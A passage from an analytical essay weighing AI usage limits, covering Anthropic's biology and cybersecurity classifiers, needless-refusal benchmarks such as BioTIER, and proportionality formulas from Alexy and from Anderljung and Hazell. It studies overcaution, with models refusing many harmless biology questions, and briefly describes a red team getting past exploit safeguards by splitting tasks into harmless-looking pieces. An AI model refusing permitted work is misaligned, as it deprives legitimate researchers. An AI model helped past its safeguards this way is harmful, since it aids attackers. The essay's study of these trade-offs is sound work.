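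The classifier also made fewer mistakes under the rules that stayed the same. It interrupted less often when people patched known flaws, wrote secure code or responded to a break-in. The 60% figure doesn't separate the two causes. Some of the improvement may only undo an earlier increase in errors, because the classifier that Anthropic introduced to end the June suspension had flagged more harmless programming requests. But Fable 5.1 produces fewer false positives than Fable 5 did at its launch, so that earlier increase cannot explain all of the improvement.

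Anthropic's tests support the new rule on source code. In one, models had to find an unknown flaw in open-source software and then develop an exploit for it. Mythos 5.1, the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, found at least a crash in 78.7% of trials. Opus 5, which was already public and allowed such searches, did so in 79.4%. Blocking these searches on Fable 5.1 would therefore have removed very little danger, unless the flaws it found were more serious in ways that a count of crashes doesn't measure.

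Mythos 5.1 was, however, much better than Opus 5 at writing exploits. It took full control of the program's execution on 17 targets, compared with four for Opus 5. When Anthropic gave the models known flaws in the Firefox browser, with some of the browser's defences removed, Mythos 5.1 wrote a working exploit in 98% of trials and Opus 5 in 52.4%. The marginal risk is much higher here, and Fable 5.1 still blocks requests to write exploits.

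Anthropic uses two systems to decide whether to block a conversation about hacking. A probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and passes anything related to cybersecurity to a separate language model, which examines it more closely. Anthropic trained that second model on harmful exchanges, jailbreak versions of those exchanges, and attacks generated by automated testers. It gave most weight to long tasks that an AI agent carries out alone, because these make widespread abuse possible.

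Fable 5.1 is better at hacking than its predecessor, so Anthropic chose a wider safety margin while it continues to improve the classifiers. Fable 5.1's classifiers still interrupt harmless work more often than Opus 5's.

On most interfaces, Fable 5.1 passes blocked hacking requests to Opus 4.8, although Opus 5 is better. This is hard to defend under the strict necessity test. Anyone can use Opus 5, so passing the requests to it would add no danger if its own safeguards still applied. Anthropic has already made this switch for biology, and would need a safety reason not to make it for hacking.

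### The Cyber and Life Sciences Verification Programs

Professionals whose work Fable blocks may be able to get access through one of two programmes. The Life Sciences Verification Program offers Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models with safeguards that allow more biology work. The Cyber Verification Program offers models with safeguards that allow more security work. In early September it covered Opus 5 but not Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic planned to add soon.

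Each programme lifts only some of the limits. When Anthropic first outlined its biology programme in June, it planned to remove the biology and chemistry safeguards but keep those on hacking, so an approved drug researcher still could not get help with an exploit. For hacking, Anthropic's classifiers block both "high-risk dual-use" and prohibited requests from the general public. Approved users can get help with some of the high-risk dual-use requests, but prohibited requests remain blocked for everyone.

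In early September, according to the software company Hyrax, both programmes were open by invitation only to vetted organisations in the United States. An equally careful virologist in Denmark could not get access. A researcher's country is weak evidence of their intentions, though Anthropic may find foreign laboratories harder to vet. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, it said it had expanded both programmes and that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedical research could apply for Mythos 5.2.

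It is unclear how many people these programmes help. The counts of 150 and then several hundred organisations are for Glasswing in the first half of the year. For biology, Anthropic referred in June only to "a small number of researchers" from various organisations. Without figures for applications, approvals and waiting times, outsiders cannot tell whether the programmes help most of the professionals whom the classifiers block or only a few.

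Anthropic also offers the stronger model's abilities in a restricted form. Its Claude Security product, available to all Enterprise customers, scans their code with Mythos 5.1 and suggests patches for a person to review. A company can thus use Mythos to repair its software without being able to ask it for an attack. This is less restrictive than reserving the model for vetted organisations, and it does little to help an attacker who doesn't have the target's code. A similar product for virology would be harder to design, because the dangerous part of an answer is often the part a researcher needs.

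As of early December, Fable 5.2 was still Anthropic's strongest public model, and these arrangements still applied to it.

### Whether the June block was wider than necessary

Anthropic defends the June block by comparing it with a delay. Holding Fable 5 back until the safeguards were much better would have kept it from everyone for "weeks or months". The block is clearly preferable, because biologists who could not use Fable 5 for their research were no worse off than if Anthropic had not released it, and programmers and lawyers gained a better tool. The improved classifier arrived 59 days after the launch. The government's order took the model offline for almost three weeks of that time, so waiting for the classifier would have deprived the public of about 40 days of use.

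However, withholding the model is harsher than the block, and almost any limit looks necessary when compared with not releasing the model at all. The block on nearly all biology should instead be compared with a narrower limit that still covers more than the old filter for weapons questions.

A critic can argue that the broad block was necessary in June only because Anthropic had not begun work on a narrower one soon enough. In August, Anthropic considered it safe for the same model, Fable 5, to answer most of the questions the company had blocked in June. Many of these, such as a patient's question about a blood test, are easy to recognise as harmless. Rewriting the rules and retraining the classifier took several weeks. Anthropic had been working with a model of this class since at least April, and it chose the launch date.

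Anthropic can reasonably reply that each exemption for easy questions gives skilled attackers another way to disguise harmful requests, and that it has to test whether the classifier can detect them. The launch may also have helped Anthropic improve the classifier, because the company said it would use retained traffic to find false positives and had no public Fable 5 traffic before June. The 85% reduction achieved by the August classifier does not prove that anyone could have built it by June.

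If no intermediate classifier was ready, the June block passes the strict test, at least as a temporary measure. But that defence becomes less convincing with each new model. When Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November, it had known for five months which researchers its biology classifier was blocking.

### The missing false negative rate

The 85% reduction in fallbacks doesn't show whether the August classifier protects as well as the June one, because the reduction would be the same whether the new classifier caught every dangerous request or missed a tenth of them. Anthropic did not publish the false negative rate needed to compare them when it announced the change. It said only that it had verified that the classifier would "still generally trigger" for harmful content and dual-use research.

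Anthropic could test whether the August classifier is better than the June one at telling dangerous requests from harmless ones by running both on the same requests. As an invented example, suppose the test includes 1,000 dangerous requests and 100,000 harmless ones. The June classifier catches 990 of the dangerous requests and blocks 90,000 of the harmless ones. The August classifier blocks only 13,500 harmless ones, which is 85% fewer. Anthropic could then adjust the June classifier's threshold until it also blocked 13,500 harmless requests, and compare how many dangerous ones each version caught.

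| June classifier after the adjustment | August classifier | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Catches 990 | Catches 990 | Anthropic could have used the narrower block in June |
| Catches 600 | Catches 990 | The narrower block needed a better classifier |
| Catches 600 | Catches 940 | The better classifier explains most of the change, but Anthropic also accepted more danger |

The first result is unlikely if the June classifier mainly recognised biology as a subject, because moving its boundary would sort requests by how biological they were, not by how dangerous. In that case the dispute is about whether Anthropic could have trained the better classifier before the launch. The answer could be in its internal records, for example in when the work began and how well earlier versions performed. The third result would not make the August change a mistake, but Anthropic would have to defend it by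 balancing, since the new block would protect less well than the old one.

Even if a classifier catches all 300 dangerous requests in a test, its true false negative rate could still plausibly be as high as 1%. The test also has to include well-disguised requests. Checking a sample of real traffic would hardly help, because if one request in a million were dangerous, reviewers would have to read about three million to find three.

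Anthropic has published much more of this evidence for hacking. It reported that Fable 5.1's classifiers flagged every harmful example in its test set, and that the model resisted an automated attacker about as well as Fable 5. An outside company, Trajectory Labs, spent roughly 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests trying to get working exploits. It succeeded in four sessions by splitting the task into harmless-looking pieces, but each time it needed a second, weaker model to supply the critical steps. Outsiders can therefore see that false positives fell in September without an obvious loss of protection.

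The public evidence on missed biology requests consists mostly of single cases. The classifier on Opus 5 let through the grant application on viruses related to smallpox, but one case does not show how often misses happen. The case also matters for Fable, because Opus 5 now receives the biology requests that Fable blocks. The physician Céline Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, stresses that Anthropic acted voluntarily in the five cases it disclosed and that the law provides no guardrails against such use.

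## What legitimate users lose

A limit that passes the necessity test still has to be worth what it costs legitimate users. Each of them loses the difference between the capability that a developer withholds and the best substitute they can still get:

lost value = value of the withheld capability − value of the best substitute

A legitimate user loses the difference in value between the restricted model and the best alternative still available, and both values should allow for price, delay and effort. Suppose Claude Fable would save a chemist ten hours on a task, Claude Opus seven, and a free model from another company six. If Fable passes the question to Opus, the chemist loses three hours. If Fable refuses outright, the chemist can still ask Opus and loses the same three hours plus a few minutes. A chemist without access to Opus would lose four hours, and one with no other tool would lose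 all ten.

Anthropic calls a fallback to Opus "a far better experience than an outright refusal". This is most true for people who don't know of a substitute, or whose AI agent would otherwise stop halfway through a long task.

Marginal risk also depends on what else people can use, so each side must assume the same substitutes when it estimates risk and when it estimates what legitimate users lose. Critics who call a limit pointless because free models are just as good must accept that legitimate users lose little by it. If a developer says its model can do what no other tool can, then limiting access takes away something scientists can't replace. The case for a limit is strongest when the available substitute is good at ordinary work but poor at the dangerous task.

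In September 2026, Bede Constantinides and Joshua Quick asked several AI models about a method for destroying human DNA in a patient's sample so that laboratories can detect the microbes in it (*Asking open models about molecular biology*, bede.im, 2026). Claude Opus 5.5 refused on biosecurity grounds. Among the substitutes they tried, the older Opus 5 answered for $2.15, and Quick, a molecular biologist, scored its answer 75%. Two open models, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, each scored 85% at their highest effort setting and cost 99 cents and 5 cents respectively.

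On this question, a researcher refused by Opus 5.5 lost little beyond the time needed to find another model. But this was a single question, and the same person wrote and graded it. The open models also had an advantage, because Opus 5 ran at a setting below their highest. At that lower setting, Kimi K3 scored 75% and DeepSeek 60%.

### Losses to people who never used the model

Limiting a laboratory's access to AI can harm patients who have never heard of the laboratory. Suppose a project has a 10% chance of producing a drug that would help 1,200 people a year, and a limit delays the drug by a month. The expected loss is 10 patients who miss treatment they would have had (1,200 × 1/12 × 10%).

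 In practice the loss is spread over everyone who has to wait, and it adds up to ten patient-years of treatment.

Some medical work continues under the limits. Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026) describes the company's partnerships with six organisations, including the drug maker Bristol Myers Squibb, and its own programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. Patients therefore lose only what the excluded laboratories would have added. Faster laboratory work also may not get a drug to patients much sooner. Anthropic's *Claude accelerates protein design* acknowledges that many parts of drug development depend more on policy and operational bottlenecks than on better science.

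Owners of unpatched software lose if a limit keeps someone from finding and fixing its flaws. *US Limits on Anthropic Fable AI Could Hurt Cybersecurity* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) raised this concern when Fable 5 went offline in June. Whoever weighs the limit should count this loss only once. If the estimate of remaining harm already includes the extra break-ins through those flaws, adding them to the burden on users would make the limit look worse than it is.

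Limits can also make it harder for outsiders to check a developer's claims. DeepLearning.AI's *Behold Mythos!* reports that Fable 5 ranked first in an independent test of factual recall, but 15th on a measure of how often a model gives a wrong answer when it should admit ignorance. Customers could learn of that weakness because the testers had access to the model. They would know much less about the weaknesses of a model that a developer kept to itself or shared only with chosen partners.

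### Counting sessions and fallbacks

When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it reported that the model's safeguards intervened in less than 5% of sessions on average. AI researchers still objected to the rerouting of biology, chemistry and cybersecurity questions, according to pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model*. Their complaint could be serious even if the figure was accurate.

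If professional biologists account for 2% of sessions, blocking all of those sessions adds only two percentage points to the overall share blocked. Safeguards that block just under 5% of all sessions could therefore exclude almost any profession that accounts for less than 5% of sessions, as Fable's safeguards excluded research biologists.

Fallback counts have a similar problem. Suppose Fable 5 redirected 1,000 biology requests a day at launch, 150 from professional researchers and 850 from patients and students. A new classifier that redirected only the researchers' requests would cut fallbacks by 85%, the reduction Anthropic reported in August, without helping any researchers. The count may even fall because the limit drives biologists away from the model, so they no longer trigger its classifier.

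Neither measure shows how much worse the substitute was, but one of Anthropic's benchmark results gives a rough idea for programming. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of coding tasks for AI agents, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9%. Fable 5.1, the same model with stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%, with Opus 4.8 taking over the cybersecurity tasks that the safeguards blocked. If the safeguards caused the whole 5.1-point difference and blocked a tenth of the tasks, the success rate on those tasks fell by 51 points.

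A more useful report would show, for each profession, how many people ran into a block, what share of their work it affected, and how well they did with the substitute.

### Tests of needless refusal

Researchers can also measure needless refusals by sending models harmless questions that sound dangerous. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) describes several early tests of this kind. OR-Bench compared 32 models and found that models that blocked more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones. FalseReject covered 44 categories of risk and showed that training a model to reason about requests could reduce needless refusals without making it less safe. FORTRESS paired dangerous requests with harmless counterparts, so that a model could not score well by refusing or answering everything.

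BioTIER applies the same idea to biology. Fifteen experts wrote 542 questions, including 144 that they thought any model should answer for anyone. Marshall and colleagues put each question to 52 models ten times. Most models answered more than 98% of the 144 harmless questions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3% and Claude Opus 4.7 78.7%, and most of the harmless questions they refused bordered on dangerous subjects. Those two models were also the best at refusing the dangerous questions.

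Newer models have not always done better. SecureBio runs the benchmark, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5 answered only 37.3% of the harmless questions on 29 October and 56.7% on 5 November. xAI's Grok 4.7 answered about 97% to 99% of them, but its refusal rate on dangerous questions fell from 88.5% to about 80% within a month.

Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the dangerous questions both before and after the change. That suggests its safeguards were wider than necessary in October, at least against people who ask directly. The test includes no determined jailbreak attempts, so Anthropic may have given up some protection against skilled attackers.

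The experts deliberately included many questions near the boundary, so a score of 56.7% doesn't mean that Opus 5.5 refuses almost half of all biology questions. In other ways the test understates what scientists lose. It has 149 questions about dual-use research that its creators think verified researchers should be able to get answered, but a model scores well by refusing to answer them for the general public. An unverified virologist could therefore lose the most valuable answers in the test without lowering the model's score. The test also gives a school question the same weight as one on which months of laboratory work depend, and it doesn't measure the quality of answers.

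### A laboratory without Mythos 5.1

Many medicines work by attaching to a particular target in the body, and scientists often begin by designing a protein, called a binder, that does this. Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 open-source design tools and sent its designs to two outside organisations for testing. Nearly 50% of the designs worked across 12 targets, compared with the 10% to 15% that Anthropic gives as the typical rate in protein design today.

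A laboratory that wanted ten working binders would have to test about 20 designs at the higher success rate of 50%, and between 67 and 100 at the typical rate of 10% to 15%. The difference matters even more to a small laboratory that can afford only five tests. If each design has the same independent chance of working, that laboratory would get at least one binder 97% of the time at the higher rate, but only 41% to 56% of the time at the typical rate.

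These figures probably overstate what the laboratory loses without Mythos, because they use the typical hit rate instead of the rate it would get with its best substitute. It could still use the same open-source tools with Opus 5. If that combination reached 35%, the laboratory would need 29 tests to get ten binders, only nine more than with Mythos. Calculating the actual loss requires Opus 5's hit rate on the same 12 targets, which Anthropic's published results don't include.

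Some evidence suggests that the gap is real. In June, Anthropic's scientists compared molecular biology hypotheses without knowing which model wrote them, and preferred those from Mythos 5 to those from Opus-class models about 80% of the time. However, Anthropic has since released better Opus models, and a preference doesn't show how much more valuable the preferred hypotheses are.

Human specialists can sometimes match Mythos. On three targets, its binders attached ten times as strongly as the best entries in public competitions, but Anthropic's comparison for a Nipah virus protein included only designs aimed at the same part of the protein. An outside entry aimed at a different part did about as well as Mythos. Losing access to Mythos may therefore matter little to a laboratory with expert protein designers, but it may prevent a laboratory without them from doing the project at all.

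### Adding up losses or justifying them to each person

Cost-benefit analysis judges such uneven losses by adding them up across all users. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects this approach in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He argues that we should act on principles that nobody could reasonably reject, and that people may object to a principle only on behalf of a single person. So on his view, a million people who would each lose a minute can't combine their losses into one large complaint.

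In Scanlon's best-known example, a technician at a television station is trapped under equipment and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuing the technician would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup match for 15 minutes. Scanlon thinks the station should interrupt it however many people are watching, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable to the technician's pain.

Suppose a developer can choose between two safeguards that protect equally well. The first is a fast classifier that blocks all advanced virology. It costs 200 virologists $20,000 each per year in lost work, or $4 million in total. The second is a slower, more precise classifier that lets the virologists work normally but delays everyone's answers a little. The delay costs ten million users $1 each per year, or $10 million.

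Adding up the losses favours the fast classifier, which saves $6 million. Scanlon's approach favours the slow one, because a virologist can object to losing $20,000 when the slow classifier would cost nobody more than $1.

Both answers have drawbacks. A developer that looks only at the total loss can exclude a whole profession to give everyone else slightly faster answers. If it looks only at the largest individual loss, it would have to choose the slow classifier even if the delay cost a billion people $1 each, a total of 250 times what the virologists would lose.

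The philosopher Alex Voorhoeve defends a compromise that adds up smaller losses only if they are serious enough to compare with the largest one. A dollar is not comparable with $20,000, so the slow classifier in the original example is also the better choice on this view. The fast one would be better if the delay cost 10,000 programmers $5,000 each. For AI limits, the compromise seems better than either extreme, although people will disagree about which losses are comparable.

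The two approaches also treat competition differently. Anthropic's own protein designers use Mythos, so an excluded laboratory might lose a patent to Anthropic or one of its partners. In a total of everyone's gains and losses, the winner's gain would offset much of that loss, but the laboratory would still have a complaint.

Scanlon's approach doesn't always favour users, since the people a limit protects can object to removing it. Someone who would die in an attack has a much stronger complaint than a virologist who loses $20,000. Scanlon's followers disagree about how much to discount that complaint when the attack is very unlikely and nobody knows who the victims would be.

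### Compensation, free substitutes and expiry dates

Compensation could settle the dispute over the two classifiers, but only if the developer actually pays it. If the developer chose the fast classifier and charged each of its ten million users 40 cents, it could repay the virologists in full, and everyone would be better off than with the slow one. The fast classifier has the better total of gains and losses even if the virologists receive nothing, but a virologist has no reason to accept hypothetical compensation. Money also can't fully replace a discovery that someone else makes first, and paying the laboratory doesn't help its patients.

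Free access to the best substitute reduces the loss by the amount the user would have paid for it. If a virologist would otherwise spend $15,000 a year on Opus, free use would cut the $20,000 loss to $5,000. Anthropic offers scientists credits worth up to $50,000 per project but limits those who work in biology and chemistry to Opus-class models. Any researcher can apply, including a physicist who can use Fable, so the credits don't make up for biologists' exclusion from Fable. They are most useful to a laboratory that could not afford enough of the weaker model, and they don't help with tasks that model cannot do.

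An expiry date reduces the loss but doesn't change which safeguard is better under either approach. If the developer needed a safeguard for only three months, the fast classifier would cost each virologist $5,000 and the slow one would cost each user 25 cents. That can change if the slow classifier won't be ready for three months, because a virologist has less reason to object to a block that is necessary until then. A researcher who can postpone the work may lose only some time, but a doctoral student whose funding ends during those three months may lose the whole project.

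## Weighing severity, probability and lost value

Judges usually balance in words, calling the burden on one side "moderate" and the danger on the other "serious", and then decide which prevails. *On Balancing and Subsumption* (Alexy, 2003) converts these words into a few coarse scores and combines them in a formula. Anderljung and Hazell use counts of requests and error rates instead. A court or a developer could apply both methods to the same classifier and get different results.

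### Alexy's weight formula

Under Alexy's law of balancing, the more a measure harms a right, the more important its aim must be. To apply this rule, a judge rates the interference with the right as light, moderate or serious, then uses the same scale to rate the harm that would follow without the measure.

Germany's Federal Constitutional Court treated the duty to print health warnings on cigarette packets as a light interference with tobacco companies' freedom to do business. Because the health risks of smoking were serious, the court found the duty clearly justified. By contrast, Alexy would rate a ban on all tobacco products as a serious interference.

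The scale also applies to harms that nobody can count in money or illnesses. The satirical magazine *Titanic* called a paraplegic reserve officer a "born murderer" and, in a later issue, a "cripple". A lower court ordered it to pay him 12,000 marks. The Constitutional Court considered damages a serious interference with free expression. It found them disproportionate for the first insult, which belonged to a series of jokes about many people and harmed the officer moderately at most. It let damages for the second stand because that insult seriously humiliated him.

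Alexy scores light as 1, moderate as 2 and serious as 4. He then adds two factors to each side. The abstract weight is how much a right counts apart from the case at hand. The right to life, for example, counts for more than the general freedom to do as one likes. Reliability is how well the evidence supports the factual claims on that side. It scores 1 if the claims are certain, 1/2 if they are plausible and 1/4 if they are merely not evidently false. The full formula is:

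weight of the restricted right = (I₁ × W₁ × R₁) ÷ (I₂ × W₂ × R₂)

I₁ is the intensity of the interference with the restricted right, W₁ the abstract weight of that right, and R₁ the reliability of the claim that the measure interferes with it. The denominator has the same three factors for whatever the measure protects, where I₂ is the harm that would follow without the measure.

The restricted right prevails and the measure fails if the result is above 1, and the measure passes if the result is below 1. A result of exactly 1 is a tie, and the legislature may decide either way. Factors that are equal on both sides cancel out, so the cigarette warnings score 1 ÷ 4, or 0.25, and damages for "born murderer" score at least 4 ÷ 2, or 2.

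The scores double at each step because Alexy thinks a right should become disproportionately harder to override as the interference grows. He also describes a finer scale with nine steps, from 1 to 256, on which life imprisonment for dropping a cigar stub would score 256. If the steps ran from 1 to 9 and the judge subtracted one side from the other, the result would be only 8.

The formula can also expose an assumption a court has left unstated. When the Constitutional Court upheld Germany's ban on cannabis, it accepted that the legislature's factual claims were only plausible. If the danger to public health gets the highest score and the abstract weights are equal, the public health side comes to 4 × 1/2, or 2. The ban then survives only if the interference with liberty scores no more than 2. Anyone who thinks a criminal ban interferes seriously with liberty must reject the judgment, unless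 they find better evidence or give public health a higher abstract weight.

### A block on virology questions

Anthropic's Fable models pass virology questions to the weaker Claude Opus 5. Since virologists still get an answer from a fairly capable model, a judge could rate the interference as moderate (2). The harm from an engineered virus would be serious (4). Suppose the judge gives freedom of research an abstract weight of 2 and the right to life a weight of 4.

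It is certain that the block hinders virologists, so R₁ is 1. Its protective effect is less certain. Besides its own tests of Fable 5, Anthropic cites the US intelligence agencies' 2026 threat assessment, according to which several states probably maintain active biological and chemical weapons programmes. But those tests had no control groups, and some scientists got around Anthropic's limits. "Plausible", or 1/2, seems a fair score. The result is:

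(2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (4 × 4 × 1/2) = 4 ÷ 8 = 0.5

The block passes. The table shows what happens if Anthropic refuses the questions outright, which would make the interference serious, or if the evidence is weaker.

| What happens to the question | Evidence that the block protects | Life weighs twice as much as research | Equal abstract weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A weaker model answers | Plausible | 0.5, passes | 1, tie |
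| Refused outright | Plausible | 1, tie | 2, fails |
| A weaker model answers | Not evidently false | 1, tie | 2, fails |
| Refused outright | Not evidently false | 2, fails | 4, fails |

The result depends heavily on the abstract weights. Most people would give life a higher weight than research, but the harm already scores 4 because people would die. A critic could say that the higher weight counts those deaths twice. Alexy treats the two factors as separate because the abstract weight is meant to stay the same whatever the facts of the case.

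The choice of scale also affects the result. On the nine-step scale, a judge might give the engineered virus 256 and the virologists' loss 32, the top of the moderate range. With equal abstract weights and plausible evidence, the result is 32 ÷ 128, or 0.25, so the tie in the first row becomes a clear pass. The three-step scale can't show such differences, because a poisoning that kills five people already scores 4, the maximum, so a pandemic can't score higher.

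A single score for the whole profession also obscures differences between virologists, because those Anthropic admits to its biology access programme lose much less than those it turns away.

Long before anyone applied balancing to AI, the philosopher Jürgen Habermas argued that it has no rational standards, so judges weigh rights arbitrarily or by unreflective habit. The legal scholar Bernhard Schlink similarly considers the results subjective. Alexy, in *Constitutional Rights and Proportionality*, answers that the numbers only stand for statements such as "the interference is serious", and that a judge has to argue for each statement. This is a good defence against the charge of false precision, but it makes the result depend on those arguments, and reasonable judges could argue for almost any cell of the table.

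*Una vez más*, a Spanish-language critique of the formula, argues that the law of balancing only limits a legislature's discretion, while the formula turns it into a rule about which side must win. If that is right, a result slightly above 1 would not be enough to strike down a block.

### Adapting the formula to the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act applies stricter rules to riskier AI systems. It bans some, imposes duties on others and leaves the rest alone. It defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm but doesn't explain how to combine them. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) reports that the European Commission has still not presented a method for doing so.

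*AI Risk Assessment* (Novelli, Casolari and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-stage method for assessing risk. In the first stage, an assessor describes a realistic scenario using factors from climate-risk research: the sources of danger, the people and values exposed, what makes them vulnerable, and the existing safeguards. The same system can therefore fall into different risk categories in different settings. For a model that answers virology questions, the assessor would have to consider whether DNA suppliers screen their orders and whether users are anonymous.

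A grid then converts likelihood and severity into one of the Act's categories. In the lowest band of likelihood, 0 to 20%, even the most severe harm counts only as "limited" risk, the category for ordinary chatbots. The grid was clearly not designed for rare disasters, since a catastrophic attack with a 1% chance of happening would count as limited risk.

In the second stage, the assessor uses Alexy's formula to check whether the category is proportionate. The numerator now measures how much the rules for that category interfere with the purpose the AI system serves, and the denominator the importance of the values the system endangers. Novelli and colleagues score both as 1, 2, 4 or 16, with 16 for an outright ban or a major harm. They leave out reliability to keep the explanation simple.

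Novelli and colleagues accept any result from 1 to 4. Alexy would let the restricted side win as soon as the result exceeded 1. Novelli and colleagues are more tolerant because they want to quantify a British safety principle known as ALARP, "as low as reasonably practicable". Under this principle, a company must keep reducing a risk until the next sacrifice would be grossly disproportionate to the safety it adds. The sacrifice may therefore exceed the benefit to some extent. A result below 1 also counts against the category, because it suggests that the rules are too soft.

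The example is an AI system that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. Public safety, which the system serves, has an abstract weight of 4, and the rules interfere with it at the maximum of 16. The competing principle, that people should be punished only for what they are guilty of, has an abstract weight of 4 and an importance of 4. The result is (16 × 4) ÷ (4 × 4), or 4, which is just within the range, so the category does not change. If one of the scores for the competing principle fell to 2, the result would be 8 and the assessor should reconsider the category. Under Alexy's own rule, the measure would already fail at 4.

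Suppose this method is applied to virology, with a block scoring 4 for interference, the threatened deaths scoring 16, and equal abstract weights. The result is 0.25, which means the block is too soft and the assessor should consider something closer to a ban. If the assessor lowers the harm score to 4 because an attack is unlikely, the result is 1 and the block is acceptable. Because the method has no separate factor for reliability, doubts about the evidence can enter only through that adjustment, where others can't easily check them. This is a serious weakness when assessing limits on AI access, because the two sides disagree more about the evidence than about how bad mass death would be.

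Gasiola and colleagues compare three ways of combining probability and severity:

- Expected risk multiplies the two and adds up the results for all possible harms. A very severe but improbable harm can then come out as a small risk.
- A balancing analysis also considers the benefits of the system's purpose, the amount by which regulation would reduce the risk, and the costs of that regulation.
- A severity-first approach begins by asking how bad the harm would be, and examines its probability only if it would be bad enough.

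On one reading, the AI Act implies a mixture of balancing and a severity-first approach, because it prohibits some practices regardless of how probable the harm is. A severity-first approach is a sensible way to decide which subjects need attention. It would include virology even though nobody can measure the chance of an AI-assisted attack. But a developer can't use it to decide how much to block, because that requires an estimate of what each extra refusal achieves.

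### The Misuse-Use Tradeoff

Anderljung and Hazell's formula is closer to that question. As in the chemistry example, it multiplies two ratios, but in full it also allows for limits that remove only part of a request's harm or value:

Value Ratio = (number of misuses ÷ number of legitimate uses) × (average harm of a misuse ÷ average value of a legitimate use)

Targetedness Ratio = (share of misuses caught ÷ share of legitimate uses wrongly blocked) × (average effect on a caught misuse ÷ average effect on a blocked legitimate use)

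The Value Ratio describes the situation before anyone intervenes. A ratio above 1 means the misuses do more harm than the legitimate uses do good. The ratio includes effects on third parties, such as the public's loss when academics can't examine a model.

The Targetedness Ratio describes the limit in two parts. The first measures how well the limit picks out misuses, and the second measures what happens to the requests it catches. For an outright refusal, the second part is 1. Suppose the limit instead falls back to a weaker model that gives legitimate users 60% of the value they wanted but gives attackers only 10% of the help. The limit then removes 90% of the harm and 40% of the value, so the second part is 0.9 ÷ 0.4, or 2.25. A fallback can therefore make a limit better targeted without any change to the classifier.

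Anderljung and Hazell define targetedness in words as the percentage decrease in the value of legitimate use divided by the percentage decrease in harm, which is the inverse of their formula. A limit that removed 90% of the harm and 10% of the value would score 0.11 by the verbal definition and 9 by the formula. They multiply targetedness by the Value Ratio and want a high product to favour the limit, so they must have intended the formula.

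They mention one detector with published error rates, an OpenAI tool for recognising AI-written text. It identified 26% of AI-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human-written text, so the first part of its Targetedness Ratio was about 2.9. They doubt that this is good enough. Whether a ratio is good enough depends on how rare the misuse is.

### Fifty harmful requests in a million

Suppose a model receives 1,000,000 requests, of which 50 are misuse. A broad classifier catches 99% of the misuse and blocks 5% of the harmless requests. A narrow one catches 98% and blocks 0.75%. A choice is justified only if preventing one misuse is worth blocking the number of harmless requests shown in the last column of the table.

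| Choice | Misuses caught | Harmless requests blocked | Break-even value of stopping one misuse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad classifier instead of none | 49.5 | About 50,000 | About 1,010 harmless requests |
| Narrow classifier instead of none | 49 | About 7,500 | About 153 |
| Broad classifier instead of narrow | 0.5 more | About 42,500 more | About 85,000 |

The broad classifier makes mistakes on a small percentage of requests, but only about one in 1,000 of the requests it blocks is misuse. This happens whenever a test looks for something very rare. Harmless requests outnumber misuses by almost 20,000 to one, so even a small error rate among them produces far more false alarms than there are misuses.

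Suppose stopping one misuse is worth 10,000 harmless requests. A developer that has both classifiers is choosing between them, and the narrow one would catch 49 of the 49.5 misuses that the broad one catches. Switching to the broad one stops another half a misuse, worth 5,000 harmless requests, but blocks about 42,500 more harmless requests. The first row of the table instead compares the broad classifier with having none, and on that comparison its catches are worth almost ten times as much as the harmless requests it blocks. But this credits it with 49 catches that the developer could have had from the narrow classifier while blocking far fewer harmless requests.

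For that reason, the decision should rest on the last row. A judge who follows Barak's strict reading of necessity can also use that row to consider the narrow classifier during balancing.

Choosing the classifier with the higher ratio of benefit to harmless requests blocked is also a mistake. Suppose stopping one misuse is worth blocking 200,000 harmless requests. The narrow classifier then has a ratio of about 1,300 and the broad one about 200, but the broad one is better. It stops an average of half a misuse more, which is worth 100,000 harmless requests, and blocks only 42,500 more of them. A developer should divide the added benefit of moving from one classifier to the next by the added number of harmless requests blocked, and make the move if the result is above 1.

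The ALARP principle also weighs the added benefit of the next restriction against its added burden, but it favors safety more often. If a regulator accepted sacrifices of up to four times the benefit, it would require the broad classifier once stopping one misuse was worth about 21,000 harmless requests.

With a fallback that has the effects assumed earlier, a blocked request loses only 40% of its value and a caught misuse loses 90% of its harm. This lowers the threshold for moving to the broad classifier from 85,000 to about 38,000.

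### Where the two methods disagree

Alexy divides the burden of a limit by the harm it prevents, so a low result favours the limit. Anderljung and Hazell do the reverse, so a high result favours it. With either method, someone has to decide how bad an attack is compared with a lost answer, because the formula can't determine that.

Both also go wrong if they compare a limit with having no limit. In the virology example, harm scored 4 in a comparison with no block at all. If the alternative is a slightly narrower block, the judge should ask how much protection would be lost by switching to it. If that loss is light, the calculation becomes (2 × 2 × 1) ÷ (1 × 4 × 1/2), or 2, and the broader block fails. A defender of the broader block would object that a request the narrower one misses could be the one that leads to a pandemic. The two sides would then disagree about whether to score the worst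 outcome or the change in risk, and Alexy's scale has no rule for that.

The methods handle probability very differently. Suppose a harmless request is worth $1 and a successful attack would do $10 billion of damage. If one misuse in 100,000 leads to such an attack, stopping one misuse is worth $100,000, and the developer should use the broad classifier. If one in a million does, stopping one misuse is worth $10,000, and the narrow classifier is better. A judge using Alexy's formula might well score both situations the same, as a serious harm with plausible evidence. The formula divides the score by at most four for weak evidence, even when the disaster is very improbable.

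Anderljung and Hazell's formula gives a figure of fifty misuses the same weight whether a developer investigated accounts or guessed. Alexy would give the guess less weight. His second law of balancing also says that a heavier interference needs more certain evidence. A developer that wants to block a whole subject should therefore need stronger evidence than one that wants to block a single kind of request.

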